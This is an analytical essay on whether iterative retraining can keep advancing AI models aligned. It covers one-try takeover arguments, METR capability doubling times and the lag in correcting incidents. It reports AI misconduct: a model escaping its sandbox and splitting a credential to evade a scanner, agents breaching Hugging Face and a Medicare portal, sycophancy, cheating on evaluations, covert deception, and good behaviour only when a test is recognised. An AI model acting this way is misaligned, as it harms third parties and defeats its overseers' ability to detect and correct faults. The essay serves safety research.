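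Some faults appear too slowly for a ten-week release cycle to help, because developers could release dozens of models before anyone noticed. Leaded petrol, for example, made engines run more smoothly, and its harm to people emerged only after decades of large-scale use.

Choosing advisers raises a similar problem. People who know little about software can't easily tell good programmers from bad ones, and Wentworth thinks this is true of most fields. A company that suspects it is asking the wrong questions can hire experts, but it can't learn to choose better ones if it can't tell when it has chosen badly.

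Wentworth takes the last and most basic failure he describes from Paul Christiano. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether to vote for Alice can't do this, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was good. Trial and error will find whatever scores well, and over time that will drift away from what people wanted. Engineers in other fields usually know what they want, but Wentworth argues that working this out is itself a central problem in alignment.

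Millidge thinks people partly choose whether they live in a world where trial and error works. He agrees that the alternative is bleak, because scientists have hardly ever solved a major problem without experiments. He concludes that researchers should put more effort into making experiments safe and informative. Statisticians who run many tests on the same data demand stronger evidence from each one. Similarly, a developer could test a model more strictly after each round of repair. The developer could also keep some tests entirely out of training and abandon any model that failed one. Millidge thinks it very likely that at least one measure of this kind would help.

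He is probably right, and a reserved test directly addresses the problem with the executive's dashboard. But it works only if the developer abandons a model that fails, which is expensive after months of work. If the developer instead repairs the model until it passes, the test becomes another dashboard. Reserved tests also do little about dangers nobody has thought of, or about harm that takes decades to appear.

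Max Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, responds to Wentworth's list in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He imagines an AI called Yunna, roughly equal to a thousand very clever people working at high speed. Its developers have tried to make it corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and helps people find its faults, but they have only partly succeeded because their training data contains mistakes. They are extremely careful. They limit how many copies run, read the copies' plain-language reasoning, study their internals and set traps for misbehaviour. Politics and competition don't interfere. Harms asks whether they could keep improving Yunna until it was fully corrigible. He thinks they would be reckless to try and would probably fail, though he is not sure of failure, as Wentworth is.

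Harms thinks watchful developers might notice a jump in ability and stop. He expects a partly corrigible AI to search its own mind for schemes and report them. He also considers corrigibility a simpler target than human values. If the AI offered ideas about what corrigibility means, software could paraphrase them before sceptical philosophers examined them, which would make it harder for the AI to persuade people with clever wording.

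Harms puts the chance of doom at 25% from sudden jumps, 50% from deception and hidden problems, and 70% from confusion about the goal. If these dangers are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.30, or about 11%. Harms describes this as thinking out loud. Assuming independence probably makes the figure too low, because a team that avoids one danger is likely to be good at avoiding the others. But even if the dangers overlapped completely, the chance of escape would be only 30%. The estimates also assume a team working under favorable conditions that no AI company has.

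Wentworth objects that trainers can reward Yunna for reports that sound as if it had searched its own mind, but can't check whether it did. Faking the search may be easier than doing it. Harms compares this to teaching algebra, where a student who gives the right answers might be cheating, but the teacher can set harder problems, leave the room or ask for an essay. Every test the student passes makes real understanding more likely. Wentworth replies that people who measure something easy in place of what they care about usually misunderstand how the two are related. He thinks they would do better to ignore the easy measurement.

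Wentworth's point about the reports is strong. His general advice goes too far, since people learn about each other's motives almost entirely through indirect evidence. But the algebra comparison also has a weakness, because an AI with goals of its own might pass every test and then fail on purpose when it matters, which a student has no reason to do.

### Before and after an AI could win

The failures Wentworth describes would be less alarming if people could always try again. Leaded petrol did great harm, but countries could still ban it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people would not get a second attempt at superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

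People who hold this view separate the time before an AI could kill everyone and resist correction from the time after. They argue that developers can safely test their methods only before that point, but the methods must work after it, because a misaligned AI would win and there would be no next release. Smooth progress doesn't remove the difficulty, since methods tested under the earlier conditions still have to work under the later ones.

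The conditions in which an AI can still be corrected differ from those in which it can't, partly because a capable AI can tell them apart. An AI that reasons well and knows it would lose has little reason to rebel. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The test fails even if the person never changes, because they can work out when stealing is worthwhile.

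His main comparison is with spacecraft. NASA's Mars Observer cost $813 million and launched in September 1992. After 330 days of flight, NASA lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the flight, built up in the feed lines, and exploded when the engine restarted.

NASA had learned from earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers, and knew the relevant physics very well. But its tests on Earth did not reproduce eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity. Yudkowsky grants that the mission would have failed much sooner without NASA's knowledge. He argues that this knowledge still wasn't enough, and that AI developers understand their models far less well than NASA understood space.

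Another of his examples is closer to retraining. Engineers could still repair the software on Viking 1, a Mars lander, by radio after launch. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. Retraining similarly depends on the model and the people around it remaining willing and able to accept the next correction. If a fault damages that willingness or ability, a fast release cycle no longer helps.

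The spacecraft comparison shows that serious engineers with relevant experience can still fail on a first attempt, but not how likely failure is with AI. Some first attempts succeed, and an AI company can build and use many intermediate systems, while NASA could not fly Mars Observer part of the way and bring it back for repairs. Judging how similar those intermediate systems are to the one that matters requires arguments about AI.

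One such argument comes from Jeremy Gillen's reading of the book. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution only to establish that training shapes a model's preferences in complicated ways that nobody understands well. They then add that some of these complications will be hard for developers to spot and repair, and that the most troublesome ones appear only after a model has deliberated and learned for a long time, after it has reflected on itself and changed its mind, or after AIs have built new AIs. On this reading, the book's conclusion depends on problems that appear late. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the situation would be different if all the complications were visible early and easy to solve.

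The argument has the least support for its claim that complications are hard to repair. Gillen notes that the chapter does not support this claim, though it gives a few examples of how hard complications are to spot. OpenAI's long-running model is slight evidence that faults can appear late, but OpenAI noticed and responded, whereas the faults Gillen describes would have to stay hidden through many rounds of correction.

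### Replies to the one-try argument

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time that failure would be irreversible. But he rejects the separate claim that they can't learn much about alignment before then, and says Yudkowsky often blurs the two. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures, measure how well they understand what happens inside a network, and study deception before any AI is capable enough to succeed at it. Christiano also expects developers to keep training their systems as abilities gradually grow, so he sees no need for one drastic leap from weak AI to strong AI.

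Christiano worries instead that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment. In most fields, failures force engineers to fix the underlying problem, but with AI they may not do so until it is too late. He concludes that the critical try makes alignment vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder as a scientific problem. The release cycle fits this worry, since it is best at repairing the faults that customers and monitors notice.

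Yudkowsky's 2026 essay is partly a reply to people who think he denies the value of experiments. He says he never claimed people could learn nothing from earlier AIs, only that they will not learn enough. On this narrow point he and Christiano are closer than their rhetoric suggests. The misunderstanding is understandable, though, because Yudkowsky's older list of reasons for pessimism contains so little in favor of experiments.

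Clara Collier makes a stronger objection in *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of the book for *Asterisk* magazine. She argues that if AI progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, "it follows that we’ll have more than one shot at the goal". She thinks the book's argument depends on a sudden break between today's systems and superintelligence, and complains that it barely explains why anyone should expect one.

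Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) with an analogy. If astronomers detected an asteroid heading for Earth with time for only one attempt to deflect it, everything people had learned about spacecraft would be relevant, but a miss would still kill everyone. Gradual progress gives developers practice on related, easier problems, which Harms thinks is valuable. But a weaker AI that tries to take over and fails doesn't give them experience with one that would succeed. He says that present work is insufficient, not that it is irrelevant.

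This answers Collier's sentence as she wrote it, and she conceded in a comment on Harms's essay that her language about sudden jumps had been careless. She kept two objections. The first is that no single level of intelligence lets an AI take over the world, because success also depends on slow laboratory work, how people respond, and what other AIs people have by then. She expects a wide range of abilities at which AIs surpass human experts but still can't take over alone, and she expects developers to learn a lot within that range. Her second objection is to the book's certainty. She would have agreed if it had argued that the chance of disaster was unacceptably high.

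MacAskill also asks how, even if present work is insufficient, anyone can be so confident that all future work will be too, including work done with the help of much more capable AI and in any extra time developers can gain. An insufficient method could still cut the risk a great deal, but the book's conclusion that only a worldwide halt will do requires such methods to make almost no difference. Neither Harms's asteroid example nor the Mars Observer example shows that. Harms himself is less confident than Yudkowsky, and he says that some of his colleagues are also more optimistic.

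### What remains in dispute

Most people in this debate accept that some future AI could take over if it tried, and that experience with weaker AIs helps. They disagree about how much of that experience will still apply to an AI that could take over.

Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, states the disagreement most usefully in a comment on *Irretrievability*. He thinks each level of AI ability brings some probability of an irreversible catastrophe, and that work with weaker AIs can substantially lower it. This repeats at each new level until a catastrophe happens or people hand over to AIs that can manage what follows. There may therefore be several critical tries, but that alone is not reassuring, because people have to succeed at every one. With a 2% risk at each of ten levels, the total risk is about 18%. If preparation halved the risk at each level, the total would fall to about 10%.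 Yudkowsky would reject such small numbers, but his spacecraft examples do not show what the numbers should be.

The chance of success at the step that cannot be repeated depends partly on whether an AI behaves differently once it could overpower humans. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accepts that the situations before and after that point differ but doubts that the difference has to matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky would reply that the machine doesn't know which country it is in, whereas an AI may know whether it could win. Shlegeris's comparison works well for a model whose good behaviour is a settled habit, but badly for one that behaves well because it would otherwise be caught.

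They also disagree about whether warning signs would come early. One alignment researcher argued online that AIs will take on larger and larger jobs, and that an inclination to act covertly should show up in some model long before any of them could take over. For no sign to appear, an early model would have to want only what a much later model could achieve, and be willing to wait for it. If people do fail, he expects them to have had many chances and missed them all. His critics answered that developers will repair the failures they see, and that nobody can test whether they caught the rest until an AI has a real opportunity to take over. The remaining failures could stay hidden even if models don't cooperate with their successors, because each model may see that rebellion would fail.

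No experiment on present models can settle this directly, but some results would shift opinion. One sceptic in the same exchange wanted to see almost no failures on tasks that models can already do. For example, models would never delete a user's code by mistake or lie in their written reasoning. Another participant warned against driving such failure rates towards zero, because researchers will see the falling numbers they produce as progress. This is the same problem as Wentworth's dashboard, so a low failure rate is reassuring only if developers have some way to find the faults that the measurements miss.

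## The view that correction works only while each cycle's gain in capability is small

How soon warning signs appear depends partly on how much each model differs from the one before it. Developers have better evidence about the next model when the current one is only slightly weaker. Some people therefore think retraining can keep models in line while capability grows only a little each round, but will stop working if capability grows much faster.

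### Learning from each generation

The reader who said that methods should carry over if each model is only 10% more capable than the last argues for this view in a comment under Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. The reader is hopeful partly because developers describe what they want in far more detail than Ev did. Ev gave humans a few crude drives. Language models train on millions of personal anecdotes, thousands of philosophy books, and court rulings on who was in the right. Some companies also write specifications of how their models should behave.

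The reader also expects fairly gradual progress, citing the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the computing power needed for training rises as the 20th power of the accuracy developers want. On that estimate, doubling the accuracy takes about a million (2^20) times as much computing power, so even huge investments would improve models slowly.

With gradual progress, developers never have to take a very large step. They can see how each generation behaves, work out what was missing from the training data or the specification, and add it before they build the next one. The reader claims only that this should make people more optimistic, not that it will definitely succeed. The reader concedes that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "could blow up this argument", especially with no human involved, and wishes that governments would ban it.

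Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment theory, reaches the same condition from a pessimistic position. She attributes many of the disagreements between Christiano and Yudkowsky to their different expectations about the speed of progress, because slow progress leaves more to learn from experiments. She shares Yudkowsky's worry that developers won't learn enough from weaker systems in time, unless they stop. She also thinks experiments are most valuable with a solid theory to interpret them, and deep learning has very little theory about how networks behave in new situations. This is a good reason to doubt that small steps are enough by themselves, because without a theory developers can't work out in advance whether a given step is small in the ways that matter.

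Another commenter under Byrnes's essay proposes the term "optimization slack" for how far a system can go between corrections. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, a learner that updates its estimates after every move has less room to drift than one that waits until the game is over. Byrnes asked what exactly would determine the slack in o1 or AlphaZero, and did not get a precise answer. He agreed that the sharp left turn would not be a problem if AIs always had about the same abilities and ways of thinking as their supervisors, who realigned them at every step, but he calls this assumption dubious.

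Byrnes accepts that correction works only while each cycle's gain in capability is small, but doubts that the gains will stay small. The disagreement is smaller than the tone of the debate suggests. Small gains also wouldn't be enough for safety, since several of the failures Wentworth describes don't depend on speed. Leaded petrol, for example, barely changed over the decades in which it harmed people.

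### Growth per cycle

None of these writers specifies how small a gain has to be. The formula below, which is this report's own illustration, can show what the answer depends on.

Suppose some measure of capability doubles every D months. After t months, it stands at 2^(t/D) times its starting value. Now suppose the correction lag, from a fault's first occurrence to its repair, is T months. Over that time, capability grows by this factor:

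growth per cycle = 2^(T/D)

If the time a repair takes (T) and the time capability takes to double (D) are both four months, growth per cycle is 2, meaning the newest models are twice as capable by the time the repair arrives. If D falls to one month and T stays at four, growth per cycle is 2 to the power of 4, or 16. If developers also cut T to one month, growth per cycle returns to 2.

Only the ratio of T to D matters. The formula doesn't include the length of a human generation, so the comparison with natural selection settles little. The result is also sensitive to acceleration. If capability starts to double in half the time and the lag stays the same, growth per cycle is squared.

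Developers can also choose how much growth per cycle they will accept and work out how quickly they must correct faults. The longest allowable lag is the doubling time, D, multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the growth factor. For 10% growth, the logarithm is about 0.14, so with a doubling time of four months, developers would have to notice, diagnose and repair each fault in about 17 days. If they take ten weeks, the typical gap between OpenAI's main releases, growth per cycle is about 50%. Steps of 10% therefore look doubtful if capability means the length of task a model can complete, but they may be realistic for measures that grow more slowly.

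### How fast capability doubles

Task length is the measure with the best-known doubling time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls it the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert would take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

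Models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

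The doubling time has shortened. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, put it at about seven months since 2019 and suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks. Most of the new values fell within the old margins of error, but the trend through them was steeper. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. At tenfold a year, horizons double every 3.6 months.

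METR extended its tests again in November, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these abilities as increasingly hard to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is still roughly 3.6 months. At that rate, a four-month correction lag gives growth per cycle of a factor of about 2.2.

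The figure of 3.6 months is rough. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the older set of tasks. A work week is well beyond 16 hours, so the newest values depend heavily on the longer tasks added in November, and measuring how long people take on very long tasks is expensive.

Cheating makes the scores harder to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR found that its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. Faults in a model's behaviour can therefore distort measures of its capability, making it harder to compare capability growth with the correction of those faults.

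The tasks are also tidier than most work. They are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential trends in other areas, including self-driving, from very different starting levels. Models do worse when success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

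Ramez Naam takes this criticism furthest in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests. He adds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predict.

OpenAI's published figures allow a rough check. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If a curve of the kind METR uses is drawn through the middle of each range, the task length at which the agents succeed half the time rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling roughly every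 five months.

Two points are too few for a reliable curve. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Still, the estimate suggests that Naam is right about the level and only partly right about the trend, at least at a 50% success rate. Two hours is about a twentieth of a work week, which matters a great deal for forecasting when AI will replace researchers but much less here, because growth per cycle depends on the doubling time and not on the level.

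Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives its growth as 14 points a year since late 2024, or 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version. These points add up rather than multiply, so the index has no doubling time, and growth during a correction lag can only be measured in points gained.

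| Measure | Rate of growth | Gain during a four-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, 2019 to early 2025 (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*) | Doubles about every 7 months | 1.5 times |
| Time horizon, November 2026 (Faisal) | Doubles about every 3.6 months | 2.2 times |
| OpenAI's research tasks, March to October 2026 (rough fit to figures from OpenAI) | Doubles about every 5 months | 1.7 times |
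| Epoch's index (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*) | 14 points a year | 4.7 points |

Progress inside a company can be faster than these figures because the newest models are not public. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with access to its internal data. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

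Nobody has established that a point on that index always corresponds to the same fraction of a doubling in task length. If it does, growing 1.9 times as fast would raise growth per cycle from a factor of 2 to about 3.7, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

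People at the companies accept that speed matters for safety. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in response to METR's findings that the rate of progress "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI doubling the rate of progress, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it.

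### How long correction takes

Correction lags are much harder to find than doubling times, because no organisation publishes them regularly. The table gives the known dates for four incidents. The last three involve AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer.

| Incident | When the fault occurred | When someone noticed | When developers repaired it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users | 24 to 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released it | By 27 April 2025 | New instructions late on 27 April; rollback began on 28 April and took about 24 hours |
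| An OpenAI agent's access to an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August 2026; exact day unknown | Unknown |
| The attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents | 11 to 13 July 2026 | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July | Unknown |
| Breaches of outside organisations during Anthropic's tests | From April 2026; exact days unknown | Unknown, but no later than 30 July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed them | Unknown |

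The GPT-4o case is the only one with a complete set of dates, and it shows how fast correction can be. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version became sycophantic, flattering people, agreeing with their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the rollout on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and started the rollback on Monday.

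The lag was about five days, counting from the start of the rollout. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, capability would grow by about 3% in that time, and the doubling time was probably longer in 2025. This easily meets the reader's 10% standard, but the conditions were very favourable. The fault showed up in ordinary conversation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users, and the company had an earlier version ready to restore.

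Five days also understates the lag, because OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. Some of its expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its release checks included no test for sycophancy and users in a small trial liked the model.

The rollback took days and removed the worst of the problem, but it left users with a model that flattered them no less than the old one had. To reduce the flattery further, OpenAI planned to refine its training and add sycophancy tests. The date when a better-trained model reached users is unknown. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch, about one every ten weeks, so a lasting repair through training could easily have taken ten weeks or more.

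In the Medicare case, the access became known after 44 to 74 days. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, capability would grow by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 before any repair could begin. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents only nine days after it started, enough time for growth of about 6%. Anthropic disclosed its breaches 91 to 120 days after the earliest one, enough time for growth by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1. This interval is probably longer than Anthropic needed to notice the breaches, since a company investigates before it makes an announcement, but it excludes any time spent on repair.

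The delay seems to depend a lot on whether someone outside the company is affected and complains. Millions of people could see that ChatGPT was flattering them, and Hugging Face had a strong reason to investigate an attack on its own systems. Nobody reported the Medicare access for weeks. Four cases can't establish this pattern, and they aren't a representative sample, since they are known only because someone eventually noticed them. Counting faults that stay hidden would make the average delay longer.

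The missing repair dates are a bigger gap in the evidence than uncertainty about the doubling time. Growth per cycle changes only modestly if capability doubles in five months rather than three and a half, but it rises from about 1.1 to more than 3 if developers take six months rather than two weeks to repair a fault in an agent. Companies could settle much of this by publishing when each serious incident happened, when they noticed it and when they deployed a repair. OpenAI does report that recorded work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, with faster growth after the Hugging Face incident. More work should shorten the time to repair, but the number of weeks worked does not show whether it did.

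(A developer can also pause training while it makes a repair, as OpenAI did with some of its training that summer, and this reduces the growth that happens during the lag.)

### Where the formula misleads

Task length does not measure danger. The fault in the flattering version of GPT-4o came from a change in training rewards and had little to do with longer tasks. The formula gives growth of only 3% during that incident, which does not measure how much harm a flattering chatbot could do in five days with 500 million weekly users. For agents that break into other systems, hacking skill matters more than average task length. METR's tasks include some cybersecurity, but a model could become much better at breaking into systems while its time horizon barely moved.

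The starting point matters too. Going from a one-minute horizon to a two-minute horizon is a doubling, as is going from one week to two, but the first was harmless and nobody knows whether the second would be. If Yudkowsky is right that correction stops working once an AI could resist it and win, even a 10% step could be fatal if it crosses that threshold. Low growth per cycle would then mean that developers had practised on a very similar system just before the threshold. That would help a lot if the next model also behaved similarly, but crossing the threshold would still be dangerous.

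The formula also needs a measure on which "twice as capable" has a definite meaning. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no such measure exists. One extra degree on a thermometer is the same amount of heating anywhere on the scale, but one extra point on a benchmark can be a trivial improvement or an enormous one. Benchmarks can therefore show that one model is better than another, but not reliably by how much.

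OpenAI's latest release shows how hard it can be to judge whether a gain in capability is small. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, released 75 days earlier, on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The rise in score seems small, but the fall in cost seems much more significant, since the same budget now buys more than three times as much work from the model. Neither figure settles whether the safeguards that worked for GPT-6 Astra will work for its successor.

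Lewis's objection is correct, and it applies to every claim about the speed of AI progress. Someone who says that progress is gradual enough for correction to work needs a scale just as much as someone who says it is too fast. The formula is still useful for comparing scenarios on a single measure, for example to see what happens if a doubling time halves, but it can't identify a safe value for growth per cycle.

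Another problem is that generations of models overlap. The formula treats correction as a single loop in which developers find a fault and repair it before moving on. In practice, they may finish training a new model before they learn what went wrong with the last one. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, three weeks after the Medicare access and weeks before the access came to light. OpenAI's web crawl for GPT-6 Astra had ended in May, so the Hugging Face attack could have influenced only the later stages of that model's training.

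Anthropic's schedule was even tighter. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. The first was finished around the time Anthropic disclosed its breaches. At that pace, a lesson that takes four months to reach the training process would miss at least two models. Each of those could have the old fault as well as new, undiscovered ones.

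Safeguards outside the model partly solve this, because a developer can apply a new monitor to every model it runs, including ones trained before the incident, without waiting for the next training run. This is a strong reason to prefer such safeguards when models arrive quickly. However, a monitor doesn't help with faults it can't detect.

The formula also assumes a constant doubling time. Christiano has modelled AI progress as a hyperbola, which rises smoothly but reaches infinity at a definite date. If that date is τ months away, a lag of T months gives growth per cycle of τ/(τ − T). With a four-month lag, growth per cycle is 1.2 when the date is two years away, 2 when it is eight months away, 5 when it is five months away, and infinite when it is four months away. Even if developers' lag never changed, growth per cycle would stay small for a long time and then rise sharply within a few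 months.

No real quantity goes to infinity, so the hyperbola can describe only part of the path at best. METR found that an exponential curve, which has a constant doubling time, fitted the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. But the doubling time has since fallen by about half, which a single exponential doesn't explain. It isn't yet clear from the data whether the growth is hyperbolic or whether one exponential gave way to a steeper one.

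Doubling times measured from one release to the next would also leave out abilities that a model gained between releases by continuing to learn. Byrnes treats this continued learning as a separate kind of progress from building larger models or using AI to do AI research. Developers would have to correct such a model while it was changing.

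## Whether retraining finds faults and removes them or leaves the hidden ones

A developer can keep the correction lag short and still make little progress, because a quick repair may only hide the fault. Companies have published accounts of their own repairs, and researchers have deliberately given models faults and then tried to train those faults away. In many of these cases, the bad behaviour stops appearing, but nobody can be sure why.

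### A repair that seems to have worked

OpenAI's long-running model, which broke out of its sandbox to enter a public contest, is the clearest published case of the release cycle working. OpenAI's tests missed the problem before staff got the model, and it appeared during limited use. OpenAI then paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, built a monitor that follows a whole session, and restored limited access.

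OpenAI measured the new safeguards only by replaying some of the earlier incidents, and it doesn't publish how many it replayed or what share the safeguards caught. In one incident they missed, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared, logged in to other machines running under its user's name, and tried unsuccessfully to access other employees' machines. OpenAI rated this low-severity, but an outside reviewer might have disagreed.

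The only support for the other claims is OpenAI's own account, including the claim that better results on tests built from incidents led to safer behaviour in ordinary use. That claim is plausible, but OpenAI's report of no serious circumvention since then covers only several weeks and few users, and OpenAI could count only the circumventions that a monitor or a user noticed.

The fault was also easy to see once someone looked. The model split up an access credential to get past a scanner while trying to recover other entrants' private solutions from the system that graded the task. It said openly, in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning, that it was getting round the scanner. The case is good evidence that limited use can reveal faults nobody thought to test for, which are one of Wentworth's worries, but it is hardly any evidence about a model that conceals what it is doing.

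### Training a model not to deceive

OpenAI had already tried to train concealment out of models in 2025, in a study with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) explains why this is harder than ordinary repair. A scheming model pretends to be aligned, or to want what its developers intend, while secretly pursuing something else. Developers normally keep training until the unwanted outputs stop, but with a scheming model, the training may have removed the scheming or taught the model to hide it better, and the two look the same from outside. OpenAI compares the model to a stock trader who breaks the law but covers his tracks so well that he looks as law-abiding as an honest trader, and more successful.

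The researchers measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task, because they could count them. In tests that simulated riskier future uses, they found such actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of rules and reason about it before acting, a method OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. The rules forbid covert action and strategic deception, and require the model to report any breach and, if it can't comply, to refuse openly and refer the matter to a person. OpenAI hoped that a model that reasoned from principles would apply them in new situations, and feared that simply punishing covert actions would only make a model better at hiding them.

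To test whether the effects of training carried over to new situations, other researchers independently built more than 180 tests. Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, although rare serious failures remained. The improvement was much smaller in conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, where deception, such as falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code, fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured deception differently in this test, so the figures aren't directly comparable, and it does not fully understand why the gain was smaller.

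One possible reason is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This rose after the anti-scheming training, but it also rose after ordinary capability training, so developers will probably get more of it even if they never train against deception. When the researchers removed passages about being tested from the models' written reasoning, covert actions became more common, and when they inserted such passages, covert actions became rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models that behaved well because they thought they were being tested.

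Nobody knows how much of the drop comes from test awareness, but awareness is unlikely to explain all of it. If o3 never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and the training only improved its recognition, then o3 would have to recognise about 97% of the tests it used to fail to bring its rate of covert action down from 13% to 0.4%. It could do that by suspecting that almost everything is a test, but then it would also behave well in most real use. It would be dangerous only if it could recognise nearly all the tests without mistaking most real use for a test.

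### How well models recognise tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how accurately 12 models tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI conversations and computer work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model a few yes-or-no questions about each record, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. Their score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

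This is well short of what a schemer would need to recognise nearly every test without also suspecting a lot of real use. But the trend is in the wrong direction, and the score measures only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not how often it wonders about tests unprompted. Some evidence on unprompted awareness comes from Anthropic, which reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested 20% of the time early in training and 80% by the end. Li and colleagues, who cite these figures, treat voiced awareness as a lower bound because a model can recognise a test without writing so. Researchers could also partly separate test prompts from real ones by reading the internal activity of all six models covered in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026).

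Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that an outside evaluator had declined to assess the alignment of a leading model, because the model so often voiced awareness of being tested that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. The evaluator was right to decline, but this left everyone without the independent check that the tests were supposed to provide.

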